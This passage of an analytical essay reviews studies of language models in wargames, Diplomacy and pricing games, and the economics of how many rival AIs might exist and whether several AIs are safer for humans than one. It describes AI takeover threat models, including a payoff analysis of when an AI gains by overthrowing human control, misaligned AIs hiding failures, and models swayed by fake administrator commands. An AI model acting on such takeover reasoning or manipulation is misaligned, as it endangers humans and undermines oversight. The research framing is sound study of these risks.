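GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in games without a deadline, and its opponents learned that they could advance safely. In games with a deadline, it sometimes attacked near the end, after its opponents had come to expect restraint. This resembles the earlier problem of a known final round. But the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so Payne couldn't fully separate their effect from that of other details in those scenarios. The number of games was also small.

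Payne also reports that the models reasoned about preventive war in every game where power was shifting from one side to the other. But the scenario given to the rising power included the line "this opportunity may not come again", so a model that repeated this argument may only have been following its briefing.

In a 2024 wargame with invented countries, Rivera and colleagues also found that most models escalated and some started arms races, which led to nuclear use in rare cases. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) instead asked eight models for advice on 151 situations, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the wording and the country that needed advice, and gave each model each prompt five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

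The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers on escalation, and almost all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers. It also recommended no escalation at all most often, in 58% of its answers.

Payne's result looks much more extreme partly because each game contained many decisions, about 31 on average between the two players. If each decision had an independent 1.9% chance of being nuclear use, about 45% of games would include it at least once. This is still far below Payne's 95%, so other differences must explain the rest. Payne's models faced an opponent that was also escalating, in a game that one side had to win. The two studies also used different models.

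Jensen and colleagues also found that a model often gives different answers to the same prompt. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. A rival trying to predict such a model would face randomness as well as deception, and might mistake a chance variation for a change of policy.

### Do language models unite against a leader?

The board game Diplomacy is better suited than a two-player crisis to studying whether a third player would help the weaker side. Seven European powers compete for territory, and players can negotiate in private but cannot enforce their promises. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) reports that Cicero, a system Meta built for the game, scored more than twice the human average in an online league in 2022. Later analysis attributed its success mainly to strategy rather than communication skill.

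*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version of Diplomacy that ordinary language models can play without special training. (This is Alexander Duffy, not the economist John Duffy mentioned earlier.) In the main test, one model played France in 20 games, and copies of a small model, Devstral-Small, played the other six powers. The models negotiated for three rounds before each set of moves.

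As a model gained territory, its relations with the other powers usually became much worse. Coalition theory requires this hostility towards a growing power, but hostility alone doesn't show that the others fought together or could stop the leader. The design also makes a coalition less likely to succeed, because the leader was often a much more capable model than its six opponents. A direct test would give three equally capable models unequal resources and check whether the two weaker ones combine as the strongest approaches half the total.

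Alliances may have restrained OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest players, in a different way. It stayed on good terms with the others even when it had a large army, and Duffy and colleagues suggest that it was reluctant to take territory from its friends. Its average score was 3.1 points higher than that of Kimi-K2, another strong model, without negotiation, but only 0.65 points higher when negotiation was allowed. The smaller lead could easily be due to chance.

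The researchers examined eight games for each of four models to see whether promises lasted. The table shows the lowest and highest rates among the four.

| Type of promise | Share broken |
|---|---|
| Staying neutral | 10–30% |
| Defence, including not attacking | 19–49% |
| Joining an attack | 60–78% |
| Supporting another power's units | 66–76% |

The models kept promises to stay out of a conflict much more often than promises to join one. This is a bad sign for coalitions against a leader, which need their members to act together because merely not fighting one another might not save whoever the leader attacks.

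But some of these broken promises were probably mistakes. The game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid, and the models had particular trouble with orders to support another unit. Duffy and colleagues also counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and used GPT-4o to identify promises and judge whether the models kept them. More capable models might therefore be more reliable allies just because they make fewer errors.

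A coalition can also fall apart if its target persuades some members to leave. In another test, all the other powers considered Turkey an enemy, and the model playing Turkey had one phase of negotiation to change their minds. Appeals to reason, fairness and empathy rarely worked. Lies worked 11% of the time, and fake commands from an administrator worked 31% of the time. Copies of Mistral-Small played all the other powers, so we can't infer much from the test about how easily a stronger model would be fooled. But the results suggest that a leader might be able to break up an AI coalition by manipulating its opponents' software instead of offering them a better deal, a danger the theory leaves out.

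According to *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), Diplomacy is also limited as a test of cooperation because it is so complicated that skill at planning matters more than skill at working with others. The paper therefore introduces a simpler conquest game in which players form and abandon temporary teams.

### Repeated games and readable programs

The prisoner's dilemma is a much simpler test. In a 2025 study that Payne summarises, he and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which models made nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that betrayed it. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this led to heavy losses against hostile opponents, and Anthropic's Claude adapted more flexibly. Payne saw similar differences between newer models from the same companies in his nuclear crisis simulations.

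A larger study by Affonso (2026), which Stanomir and colleagues describe, covered 25 models and more than 800,000 decisions. Some models cooperated until the end of the game, although by the usual reasoning about a known last round they should have stopped earlier. GPT-5.2 did the opposite when it faced a deadline in Payne's crises. The difference may be due to the stakes, because betrayal in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma earns a few extra points, whereas the final turn of a crisis could decide the whole game.

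Stanomir and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 play a repeated game together. In each of 1,000 rounds, every model chose either to cooperate or to act aggressively by cutting prices. At first, each model received 10 points if all four cooperated, while a single aggressor received 25. More aggressive models earned more in the long run, and the most cooperative were vulnerable to exploitation.

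In the last phase, the models lost five points for each aggressive choice, and they became more compliant. A lone aggressor would still have received 20 points instead of 10, so the fine did not remove the incentive to be aggressive. Because the fine applied to cutting prices, which is what breaks up a cartel, the experiment suggests that a modest penalty can help several models keep cooperating. Stanomir and colleagues instead interpret the change as evidence that regulators can break up cartels of AIs.

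None of these players could see how its opponent would decide. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) examines language models in games where players submit programs that read each other's code, a setting called program equilibrium. The submitted programs are binding, unlike the announcements in Payne's crises, where the models often ignored their own. But success in these games would not show that an AI can solve the earlier problem of checking a rival's promise, because the experimenter runs the submitted programs and players don't have to verify that their rivals are using them.

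### Do copies of one model act as one player?

Several of these experiments gave copies of the same model opposing goals, and the copies behaved as separate players. A single owner of all four firms in Lee's market would capture all the extra profit from cooperation, but four copies of Claude captured 79% of it and four copies of GPT-5 nano captured none. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that pairs of the same model did not collude more strongly than pairs of models from different companies.

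In Payne's simulated crises, the result depended on the model. When Claude played itself, nuclear weapons were used by the fourth turn and the game ended in the seventh. GPT-5.2 played itself for all 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Sharing code with an opponent may make it easier to predict, but this helps a side that wants to attack as much as one that wants peace.

Copies may behave more like one player when nobody assigns them to opposing sides. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in one incident joined a shared attack. Independent agents would probably not coordinate nearly that much by accident, but around 500 agents did not join. An oligopolist with a million copies might therefore control fewer of them than the game-theoretic models assume.

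### What would carry over to powerful rivals?

The prompts strongly influenced all of this behaviour. A few words about undercutting changed prices in Fish and colleagues' market. In Diplomacy, strongly aggressive instructions raised Devstral-Small's record from 3 wins in 10 games to 9 in 10. Jensen and colleagues found that adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three of their eight models choose nuclear options more often. These experiments show how models pursue goals that people give them, but not what goals an independent AI would have or how much it would risk to achieve them.

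The stakes were also artificial, since no model lost anything when its country was destroyed or its firm made no profit. A model might recognise that a war is simulated and escalate because nobody can be hurt, or it might suspect a safety test and behave more peacefully than it otherwise would. Researchers can't tell which of these happened from the choices alone, and a model's written reasons may not reflect what produced its decision.

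The difference between the pricing and crisis results fits the theory that cooperation is harder when a single betrayal can be decisive. A seller that undercuts the others can't destroy them, whereas most of Payne's games ended when one side knocked the other out, with no third power to respond. But Payne's prompts asked the models to act as rival national leaders, so the structure of the game may not be the only reason they fought.

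Results for particular models go out of date quickly. Fish and colleagues collected their main data in December 2023 and January 2024, and the models that played Diplomacy date from 2025 or earlier. Lee's models were newer, but they were cheap versions with little or no reasoning, and a serious competitor probably wouldn't put them in charge of important decisions. In Fish and colleagues' two-seller market, prices stayed high when GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-4, but in Lee's four-seller market, replacing Claude with GPT-5 nano eliminated the gains from cooperation.

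## What changes when there is one AI, a few, or very many?

The experiments above had between two and seven players, and adding even one seller could make cooperation much harder. The differences are greater when an AI has no rivals, or when there are so many players that no single one has much effect on the outcome.

| | One AI | A few AIs | Very many AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What mainly decides the outcome | The AI's goals | Strategy and bargaining | Prices and selection |
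| What one AI's choice changes | Everything | What is best for its rivals | Almost nothing |
| Main tools for forecasting | Decision theory | Game theory | Economics and evolutionary theory |

A secure singleton can pursue very wasteful goals because no competitor will take its resources. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), Millidge points out that wealth and ownership would mean little under a singleton, since people would keep their property only if it let them. He notes that economists who discuss capital and trade after advanced AI arrives therefore usually assume, often without saying so, that there will be many independent AIs. In a large population, an AI's goals matter less to the overall result, because AIs without wasteful goals may outcompete those with them.

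### How one seller's influence fades

A simple market shows how quickly each seller's influence shrinks as the number of sellers grows. The laboratory markets of Huck and colleagues used Cournot competition, in which sellers choose quantities and the price adjusts until everything sells.

Suppose N rival AIs rent out copies of themselves as workers. The most any customer would pay is $14 an hour, which is $12 more than the $2 an hour it costs to run a copy. The price falls by $1 for every extra million hours the AIs offer.

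Let m be the margin, meaning the price minus the cost. An AI that offers slightly more work earns m on each extra hour, but it also pushes down the price of the hours it already sells. These two effects cancel out when it sells m million hours. If all N AIs do this, they sell Nm million hours in total, which lowers the price by Nm dollars. The margin is therefore 12 − Nm, and solving for m gives

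m = 12 / (N + 1).

| Number of AIs | Margin per hour | Profit of each AI | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6 | $36 million | $36 million |
| 2 | $4 | $16 million | $32 million |
| 3 | $3 | $9 million | $27 million |
| 11 | $1 | $1 million | $11 million |

If one of three AIs left this market, the margin would rise by a third, from $3 to $4. The rise would be only 9% if one of eleven left, and 0.1% if one of a thousand left, so an AI in a market of a thousand can safely ignore its effect on the price.

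*Efficiency properties of strategies market games* (1980) extended Cournot's result to a much wider class of markets. Two of its main conditions are that the traders' identities make no difference, and that what each trader receives depends only on its own action and the average action of everyone. Powerful rivals could easily violate the first condition, for example by trading only with allies.

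### Bargaining as the number of traders grows

With few traders, the result also depends on who bargains best. Economists study this with the core, the set of outcomes where no coalition's members could all do better by withdrawing and trading only among themselves. Unlike the coalitions in Niou and Ordeshook's theory, these coalitions can use only what their members own and cannot seize anything from outsiders.

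In 1881, the economist Francis Edgeworth conjectured that the core shrinks as the number of traders grows. HET Website's *Edgeworth's Conjecture* explains that he proposed to take a simple case and keep adding competitors instead of trying to solve the general problem.

For example, suppose AI A owns 12 units of energy and AI B owns 12 chips. Each AI values what it holds at the square root of its energy times its chips, so neither resource is useful without the other. An efficient trade leaves each AI with as many chips as units of energy. With only these two AIs, every such division is in the core, because neither can produce anything by itself. A might end up with 9 units of each resource and B with 3, just because A is more stubborn.

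When there are two AIs of each type, the same division can fail. If each A still gets 9 of each resource and each B gets 3, the two B's can make a deal with one A and leave out the other. Those three own 12 units of energy and 24 chips, worth √(12 × 24), or about 17. They were getting 9 + 3 + 3 = 15 before, so they can all do better. The table shows which divisions no group can improve on by making its own deal.

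| AIs of each type | What each A can get in the core |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 12 |
| 2 | 4.97 to 7.03 |
| 3 | 5.39 to 6.61 |
| 10 | 5.84 to 6.16 |
| 100 | 5.98 to 6.02 |

The range closes in on 6, the competitive outcome, which is what the AIs would get if they all accepted a market price of one chip per unit of energy. According to *The Edgeworth Conjecture*, Debreu and Scarf gave the first proof of such a result in 1963. They showed that if every type of trader is copied again and again, only competitive outcomes stay in the core. An AI then gains nothing by holding out for better terms, since its partners can replace it with an identical one.

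HET Website's *Atoms Revisited* describes results from the early 1970s in which an economy with a few large traders still reaches the competitive outcome, under certain conditions on their size and character. Conquest is a more serious problem for applying the theorem to AIs. If a majority can take A's energy, A's ability to find other trading partners does not protect it.

Having many rivals also makes it impractical to examine coalitions one by one. N rivals can form 2ᴺ − 1 coalitions, if a single rival counts as a coalition. Three rivals can form 7, ten can form 1,023 and thirty can form more than a billion. The number of possible combinations of strengths also grows quickly. If each rival can be at one of ten levels of strength, there are 1,000 combinations for three rivals and 10 billion for ten. Identical rivals are easier to analyse, because only the size of a coalition matters, but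 real AIs would probably differ in many ways.

Economists often model a large population as a continuum, in which each player is too small to affect the total. Green (1984), in *Continuum and Finite-Player Noncooperative Models of Competition*, calls the anonymous interaction of many agents "markedly different from small-numbers strategic conflict". He defines exactly when a continuum is the limit of games with more and more players. If it is not, a model with infinitely many AIs might be misleading about a world with a million.

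### Catching one cheat among thousands

A few rivals can often work out who broke an agreement, but a large population may not even notice that anyone did. Suppose each AI has agreed to use 1 megawatt of power, but its use varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.1 megawatts. The others can see only the total. They raise an alarm if the total is more than two of its own standard deviations above the agreed total, which happens by chance 2.3% of the time.

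With four AIs, the total has a standard deviation of 0.2 megawatts. An AI that cheats by using 2 megawatts instead of 1 raises the total by five standard deviations, which increases the chance of an alarm from 2.3% to 99.9%. With 10,000 AIs, the standard deviation is 10 megawatts, and the same cheat increases the chance of an alarm only from 2.3% to 2.9%. As shown earlier for the shared solar array, fighting after alarms deters cheating among N AIs only if a cheat makes an alarm more than N times as likely. With 10,000 AIs, a cheat makes an alarm only about 1.3 times as likely, so fighting doesn't deter it.

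Green (1982), in *Noncooperative Price Taking in Large Dynamic Markets*, proved a general version of this result, which he first published in 1980. Unless information is extraordinarily precise, firms in a large market are too hard to observe for the threat of punishment to sustain cooperation, so they treat the market price as given.

The size of the gains from cooperation also matters. *Self-enforcing collusion in large dynamic markets* (1984) finds that as the number of firms in repeated Cournot competition grows without limit, they can still collude only if demand grows as fast as the number of firms and a further condition on prices and costs holds.

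Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, calculate how much information a large group needs. If nobody ever makes mistakes, a single yes-or-no signal each period is enough for a group of any size, because it can show whether everyone cooperated. But if each player occasionally slips by accident, somebody in a large group slips almost every period, and the signal becomes useless. Cooperation is impossible if

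(1 − δ) × N / C

is large, where δ is the discount factor and C measures how much information the public signal can carry about individual behaviour. If the population grows a thousandfold and its members are no more patient than before, C must also grow roughly a thousandfold to keep the ratio the same.

Random audits of individual players come close to using this information as efficiently as possible. Punishing everyone at once, as in a price war, works very badly, because in a large group it could sustain cooperation only if the players' patience grew exponentially with their number. As an example of individual monitoring, Sugaya and Wolitzky cite Quebec's government-approved maple syrup cartel, which tracks the sales of each of its more than 7,000 producers. Those who cheat can face searches, fines and eventually the loss of their farms.

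Anonymity makes cooperation harder still. In *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, Sugaya and Wolitzky study players who meet random, anonymous partners, some of whom may be committed to a single action. Under a mild condition on how many committed players there might be, cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma becomes impossible.

A population of AIs need not be anonymous, though. Millidge suggests that AIs might read one another's internal states and remember every past betrayal. If this were easy to do, it could allow millions of AIs to cooperate. But something would have to punish the AIs that cheat, and an enforcer that no group of AIs could defy would itself be a singleton.

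### An economy of copied minds

The number of AIs could grow enormously because copying software is easy. Starting from one AI, a population that doubled every month would exceed a billion after 30 months. Millidge considers a world where AIs copy themselves up to the Malthusian limit, the largest population the available energy can support. He credits the economist Robin Hanson with an early account of such a world in *The Age of Em*. Hanson's workers are "ems", which are emulations of human minds that run on computers, but Millidge thinks AIs are more likely.

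In the Cournot example, copying could drive the earnings of each copy down to its running cost, but only if there are very many competing owners. A copy costs $2 an hour to run, and as long as copies earn more than this, somebody can profit by making another. A single owner of all the copies would stop when they earned $8 an hour, because more copies would reduce its total profit. Three competing owners would stop at $5, and eleven at $3. With a very large number of owners, a copy would earn almost exactly $2.

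Copying AIs turns an oligopoly into a world of very many rivals only if the copies work for themselves or for many different owners. Copies with the same goals are still one rival. If there are only a few owners, they keep a surplus that they can spend on whatever they value, or on weapons.

Many people fear that competition that leaves no surplus would gradually destroy AIs' values. Suppose half of all AIs put everything into growth and double their numbers each year. The other half give up a tenth of their potential growth to help humans, so their numbers grow by 90% a year. Even if no helpful AI is attacked or changes its values, the helpful AIs' share of the population falls from 50% to 26% in 20 years, 9% in 45 years and 1% in 90 years.

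Millidge has made this argument himself, and he describes another way values could erode. AIs that keep learning from one another might slowly change their opinions, and almost any random change would take them further from what humans want. AIs could also exchange parts of their learned software, as bacteria exchange genes. This could spread new traits through the population very quickly and make its members more alike.

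Millidge has also argued that intense competition doesn't have to produce a single type of ruthless AI. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that looks much the same everywhere, yet there are many kinds of plankton. One reason is frequency-dependent selection, in which a type does worse as it becomes more common because other species adapt to exploit or resist it. Rarer types face less of this pressure. He calls this the "continuum limit" of coalition politics, because the success of one type creates opposition to it.

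A standard example from evolutionary game theory has two types of AI, which meet at random and compete for resources worth 10. Two yielders share the resources and get 5 each. A raider takes all 10 from a yielder. Two raiders fight, and after the damage each loses 5 on average. If x is the share of raiders in the population, the average payoffs are

raider: 10 − 15x, yielder: 5 − 5x.

When raiders are very rare, they get almost 10 and yielders almost 5, so raiding spreads. When raiders make up 80% of the population, they lose 2 on average while yielders gain 1, so raiding declines. The population settles at half raiders and half yielders.

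Frequency-dependent selection needs no agreement among the AIs, so it avoids the problem of allies that leave the fighting to others. But it works through growth and decline over many generations, which is too slow to stop a surprise attack. It also protects only types that do better when they are rare. The AIs that helped humans in the earlier example grew more slowly than the others whether common or rare, so it would not have saved them. The natural ecosystems we can observe are those that lasted, so they are weak evidence of how often a new one would collapse.

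Millidge replies more broadly that competition can favour cooperative values, since groups that work together can defeat individuals that don't. He thinks kindness and anger at cheats evolved among humans partly for this reason. He lists several conditions for this to happen, including roughly equal power, gains from trade, and memory of how others behaved. The results on large groups suggest that memory would be the hardest condition to meet in an anonymous population. Even if AIs cooperated with each other, competition would favour helping humans only if doing so gave AIs some advantage.

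### What sets the number?

The cost of entry limits the number of competitors in a market. Suppose each seller in the Cournot example must first pay to train an AI. If training costs $9 million, three sellers can break even, because each earns $9 million before this cost. If it costs $1 million, eleven can. But if the training cost and the number of customers both grow tenfold, each seller's earnings before the training cost also grow tenfold, so the market can support the same number of sellers as before.

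This is why Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, compare the cost of training with demand. (Goldstein also co-wrote *The Polarity Problem*.) A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several could. Some legal scholars think AI fits this description, because training is expensive while answering each additional question is cheap. They add that a popular AI collects more data from its users, which helps it improve and attract more users.

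Goldstein and Salib reply that training GPT-5 may have cost around $1 billion, while OpenAI expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. They also think user data matters less now that developers improve AIs mainly by having them practise on problems with checkable answers. They expect new competitors to keep entering the market, because the cost of matching a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a competitor could match a $1 billion model for $125 million two years later.

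But a company that can make money by following the leaders might still produce an AI too weak to survive an attack by theirs. If resources double every four months, an AI six months behind has only about 35% of the leader's resources. There may therefore be many more AI developers than strategic rivals.

Advances in AI could still leave fewer firms in the markets that use it. Turegeldinova, Amralinova and colleagues (2025), in *AI as a Centripetal Technology*, model firms that sell AI-made content such as designs or videos. As AI improves, it makes production cheaper, but it also makes the firms' products more alike and raises the fixed cost of the tools they need. With two firms, each one's profit is

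t² / (4κ) − F,

where t is how much customers care about differences in style, κ (kappa) is how quickly the cost of being original rises, and F is the fixed cost. The price is the cost of production plus t²/κ.

Suppose that t is 2, κ is 4, production costs 3 and F is 0.1. The price is then 4, and each firm makes a profit of 0.15. If better AI lowers t to 1 and the production cost to 2, but raises κ to 5 and F to 0.15, the price falls to 2.2 and each firm loses 0.1, so they cannot both stay in business. In a version of the model with many firms, the number that can survive also falls as AI improves. Customers can therefore pay less even as the market becomes more concentrated.

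Recent evidence suggests that competition among AI developers has increased. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of developers of language models rose from 9 to 47, the number of their models rose from 22 to 453, and quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80%. Over three years, the number of developers offering the best available quality at some price rose from two to eight.

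These figures count against applying the model's prediction to AI developers so far, but they don't refute the model itself, which describes firms that sell content rather than firms that develop AI. Falling prices alone can't settle the question, because the model predicts them and a market full of new competitors would also produce them. The crucial assumption is that fixed costs rise with capability, which seems right for firms that want the best AI but not for followers that match last year's AI at a fraction of the cost.

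The OECD still describes the market as "highly oligopolistic" and expects the risks to competition to grow. In 2023, Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the main chips used for AI, and three companies provided 74% of cloud computing. Dozens of AI developers could therefore depend on a few suppliers. An AI that gained control of those suppliers could weaken many rivals at once.

Copying could also turn one expensive training run into many rivals, because anyone who has a model's weights can run it without paying to train it again. This would happen if different groups gave their copies conflicting goals. Training costs would still limit the number of different designs. Physical resources would limit how many rivals could be powerful, since each would need enough chips and energy to defend itself.

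Mergers reduce the number of rivals, but the incentive to merge depends on what the rivals are competing for. In the Cournot example, two of the three sellers together earn $18 million. If they merged, the merged seller would earn only $16 million, while the third seller's profit would rise from $9 million to $16 million. Ignoring fixed costs, the two would rather stay separate. But if each must also pay $9 million for training, a merger saves one of these payments and becomes profitable. When the last two sellers merge, their total profit rises from $32 million to $36 million even without any savings.

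Rivals that can seize resources have a stronger reason to merge. In the earlier example with shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, any two that merged could take everything from the third.

Millidge suggests that expansion into space could also change the number of rivals. He thinks an AI with enough time to establish itself in a distant region would be very hard to dislodge, because warfare over such distances seems mostly to favour the defender. One AI might therefore try to control most of the Sun's energy and stop the others from launching probes. Its rivals could survive on Earth while it took almost everything else. If several AIs launched probes, however, each might keep its own region for millions of years, and their colonies could gradually diverge and become many more rivals.

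## Are humans safer with several rival AIs than with one?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that humans would be safer with several powerful AIs than with one. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If one AI defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that the winner is aligned. If many AIs survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned, so humans will almost certainly have some powerful advocates.

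An oligopoly has too few AIs for that near-certainty. If each of three AIs has an independent 10% chance of being aligned, the probability that none is aligned is 0.9³, or about 73%, which leaves a 27% chance that at least one is. That chance rises to 41% with five AIs and 65% with ten.

These figures are too high if the AIs tend to fail together. Developers who use similar data and methods might all make the same mistake and give their AIs the wrong goals. If three AIs always turned out alike, humans would have an advocate only 10% of the time, as with a single AI. If there were a 50% chance that the three turned out alike and a 50% chance that they turned out independently, the figure would be about 19%.

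More varied training would make the failures less correlated, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that it might also make it harder to align every AI with the same strategy. If it cut each AI's chance of becoming an advocate from 10% to below about 3.5%, three independent AIs would be less likely to include an advocate than if humans had built a single AI trained in the usual way. Encouraging more AI projects also makes it less likely that humanity will decide not to build such AIs at all, and harder to find and disable the dangerous ones.

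### Is one advocate enough?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein write that humans may need a "critical mass" of aligned AIs. The table shows how much human safety depends on the size of that critical mass when there are three AIs, each with an independent chance of being aligned.

| Aligned AIs needed | If each has a 10% chance | If each has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of three | 27% | 99.9% |
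| At least two of three | 2.8% | 97% |
| All three | 0.1% | 73% |

With a single AI, the corresponding chances are 10% and 90%. Three AIs are therefore safer than one if a single advocate can protect humans. If it takes two advocates, three AIs are safer only when each is more likely than not to be aligned. If it takes all three, a single AI is always safer.

An aligned AI with unaligned rivals might be too weak to do much for humans. Suppose three AIs have 40, 35 and 25 per cent of all resources, and only the weakest is aligned. As in the earlier example, it might have to give the leader 10 percentage points to survive an attack, leaving 15 for itself and the humans it protects. Arming could use up two thirds of its resources, as in the guns-and-butter model, whereas an aligned AI with no rivals could use almost everything it has to help people. Rivals could also threaten humans to extract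 concessions from the aligned AI.

If all AIs are equally powerful, aligned ones control 10 per cent of resources on average, however many AIs there are. A single AI is either aligned and controls everything or is not aligned at all, while a hundred independent AIs almost certainly include some aligned ones with a modest share. Having many AIs is therefore much better for people who mainly want humanity to survive, since a small part of the world's resources may be enough for that. People who value every extra unit of resources equally gain nothing from having more AIs, and they are worse off if the AIs spend resources on weapons.

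Several AIs might also give humans a chance to learn from early failures. According to *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, a single dominant AI must be aligned perfectly at the first attempt, because nobody could correct it afterwards. Suppose instead that developers build three AIs in turn, and that humans survive each failure and learn enough from it to raise the next AI's chance of being aligned by 10 percentage points. If the chances are 10%, 20% and 30%, the probability that at least one AI is aligned is about 50%, compared with 27% if all three chances stayed at 10%.

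Developers can learn from one AI's failure only if they have enough time to find out what went wrong before they build the next. If a new AI took the lead about every seven weeks, as recent models have, developers might finish training the third before they understood why the first failed. A misaligned AI would also have a reason to hide its failure, and it would remain a dangerous rival after developers discovered the problem.

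### Can one hostile AI ruin the peace?

The opposite worry is that humans need every AI to be peaceful. Saklakov's *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) examines when an AI would gain by overthrowing human control. In the model, the AI receives a payoff of 1 each period, humans have a fixed chance of shutting it down, and a takeover always succeeds but immediately reduces the AI's payoff.

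In one example, the chance of shutdown is 1% per period and the AI's discount factor is 0.99. Cooperation is then worth

1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50.

After a takeover, the AI would receive 1 unit in every later period with no risk of shutdown, which is worth 99 units. It therefore gains by taking over unless it would lose more than about 49 units in the process.

Saklakov argues that if an AI would lose nothing by attempting a takeover, no stable peace with humans is possible, because humans who understood its incentives would try to shut it down first. If the AI would lose by fighting, peace can be an equilibrium. This theorem covers only one AI and a united human authority. For several AIs, Saklakov conjectures, but does not prove, that a single AI with nothing to lose by seizing power could destabilise the system by starting an arms race or a war that draws in the others.

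The conjecture is plausible, but rivals can either weaken or strengthen an AI's incentive to attempt a takeover. Suppose an attempt reduces the AI's payoff by 1 unit, and an AI that fails gets nothing afterwards. If the chance of success is s, the attempt is worth 99s − 1, which is better than cooperating only if s is above about 52%. An AI that would attack if it faced only humans would therefore stay peaceful if rivals lowered s below this threshold.

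But the AI might also fear its rivals. If they raised its chance of destruction from 1% to 5% per period, cooperation would be worth only about 17. If a takeover would remove both its rivals and human control, an 18% chance of success would be enough to justify the attempt. So an AI with dangerous rivals may be willing to attack with a much lower chance of success.

### When would humans have leverage?

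Humans without an advocate might still survive if the AIs needed their help. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare such humans to small states, which can have influence as members of a larger coalition. The earlier test for an essential rival shows when this is possible. Suppose humans hold 5 per cent of all resources and the AIs hold the rest.

| AIs' shares | Are humans essential? |
|---|---|
| 48, 47 | Yes |
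| 51, 44 | No |
| 40, 30, 25 | No |
| 46, 25, 24 | Yes |

In the first case, neither AI has a majority, but either would have one with the humans' help. In the third case, any two AIs already have a majority, and no single AI can reach one with only the humans' 5 per cent. Humans with this share can create a majority only by joining an AI or group of AIs that holds more than 45 per cent of resources but no more than 50.

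Such a balance may be rare and short-lived. If two AIs divided the other 95% and every division were equally likely, humans would be essential only about 5% of the time. A shift of 3 points between the AIs would turn the first case into the second, where humans have no leverage.

While the balance lasts, though, it can protect humans even from AIs that don't care about them. If the AI with 48 per cent seized the humans' resources, it would have 53 and could eliminate its rival, so the rival has to stop it. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* similarly suggests that some AIs might block an attempt to exterminate humans because their extermination would benefit a competitor more. This motive is weaker when the AIs have 40, 30 and 25 per cent, because taking everything from humans would bring the leader only to 45. The others could let it happen without immediate danger.

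The calculation also assumes that humans can deliver their 5 per cent to an ally. Human control of chip factories and power plants might help an ally a lot if the AIs depend on them, but it would help little if an AI could seize them before a human government decided whom to support.

### Deals that leave humans out

The two AIs with 48 and 47 per cent could also agree to divide the humans' share. If the first took 2 points and the second took 3, each would have exactly half. As in Wagner's example, distrust would protect the humans unless the two AIs could make a binding agreement. AIs might make one by showing each other their code, but humans have no code to show.

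Colonial history suggests that fierce rivals can cooperate at the expense of outsiders. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European powers agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African state took part. The same powers kept competing and fought a world war thirty years later. Humans between two evenly matched AIs would be in a position closer to that of Siam, now Thailand, which kept its independence between British and French colonies but gave up territory to both.

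AIs with different goals can still make such a deal, and their differences may even make it easier. If one AI mainly wants metal and another mainly wants energy, they can divide a territory so that each gets most of what it values. The AIs could also merge their goals and leave out human goals, as in one ending of AI 2027.

### Harm that no AI intends

AIs that never agreed to harm humans might still harm them by fighting one another. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that humans could become a "civilian casualty" of a long war, even if many of the AIs were aligned. An AI can keep copies of itself underground or in space, but people need food, clean air and a narrow range of temperatures.

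This danger can outweigh the better chance of an advocate. Suppose one advocate is enough to protect humans from everything except a war between AIs, and each year there is a 1% chance of a war that kills everyone. With three independent AIs, humans' chance of survival starts at 27% but falls below 10% after about a century. With a yearly risk of 5%, that takes only about 20 years. With a single AI, whether humans survive is decided just once, when it takes control, because it has no rivals left to fight. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that if conflict between AIs is likely enough, it could be safer to gamble on a single AI.

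Peaceful competition could also endanger humans. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes companies that hand over more and more of their management to AI, because those that refuse fall behind. The companies increasingly trade with each other instead of serving people. Together they use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, although no AI intends to kill anyone. Stopping a single company wouldn't help, because others would take over its work.

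A few AIs would have a better chance of preventing this than a large population, where competition can eliminate any AI that gives up growth to help humans. Three AIs could agree to leave farmland alone and check that the others complied. But they would do this only if at least some of them cared about humans or gained something from them. Even an AI that cared might do the same as its rivals if they were turning farmland into weapons factories and it expected to fall behind.

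### Could trade make peace worthwhile?

Trade with humans might give even misaligned AIs a reason to want peace. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AIs the legal right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They start with a game between humans and one misaligned AI, with the humans' payoff listed first.

| | AI attacks | AI keeps the peace |
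|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans keep the peace | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack. For the humans, attacking means shutting down or reprogramming the AI, which present law allows its owner to do. Threatening the AI with further punishment would add little deterrence, because it already expects to lose everything.

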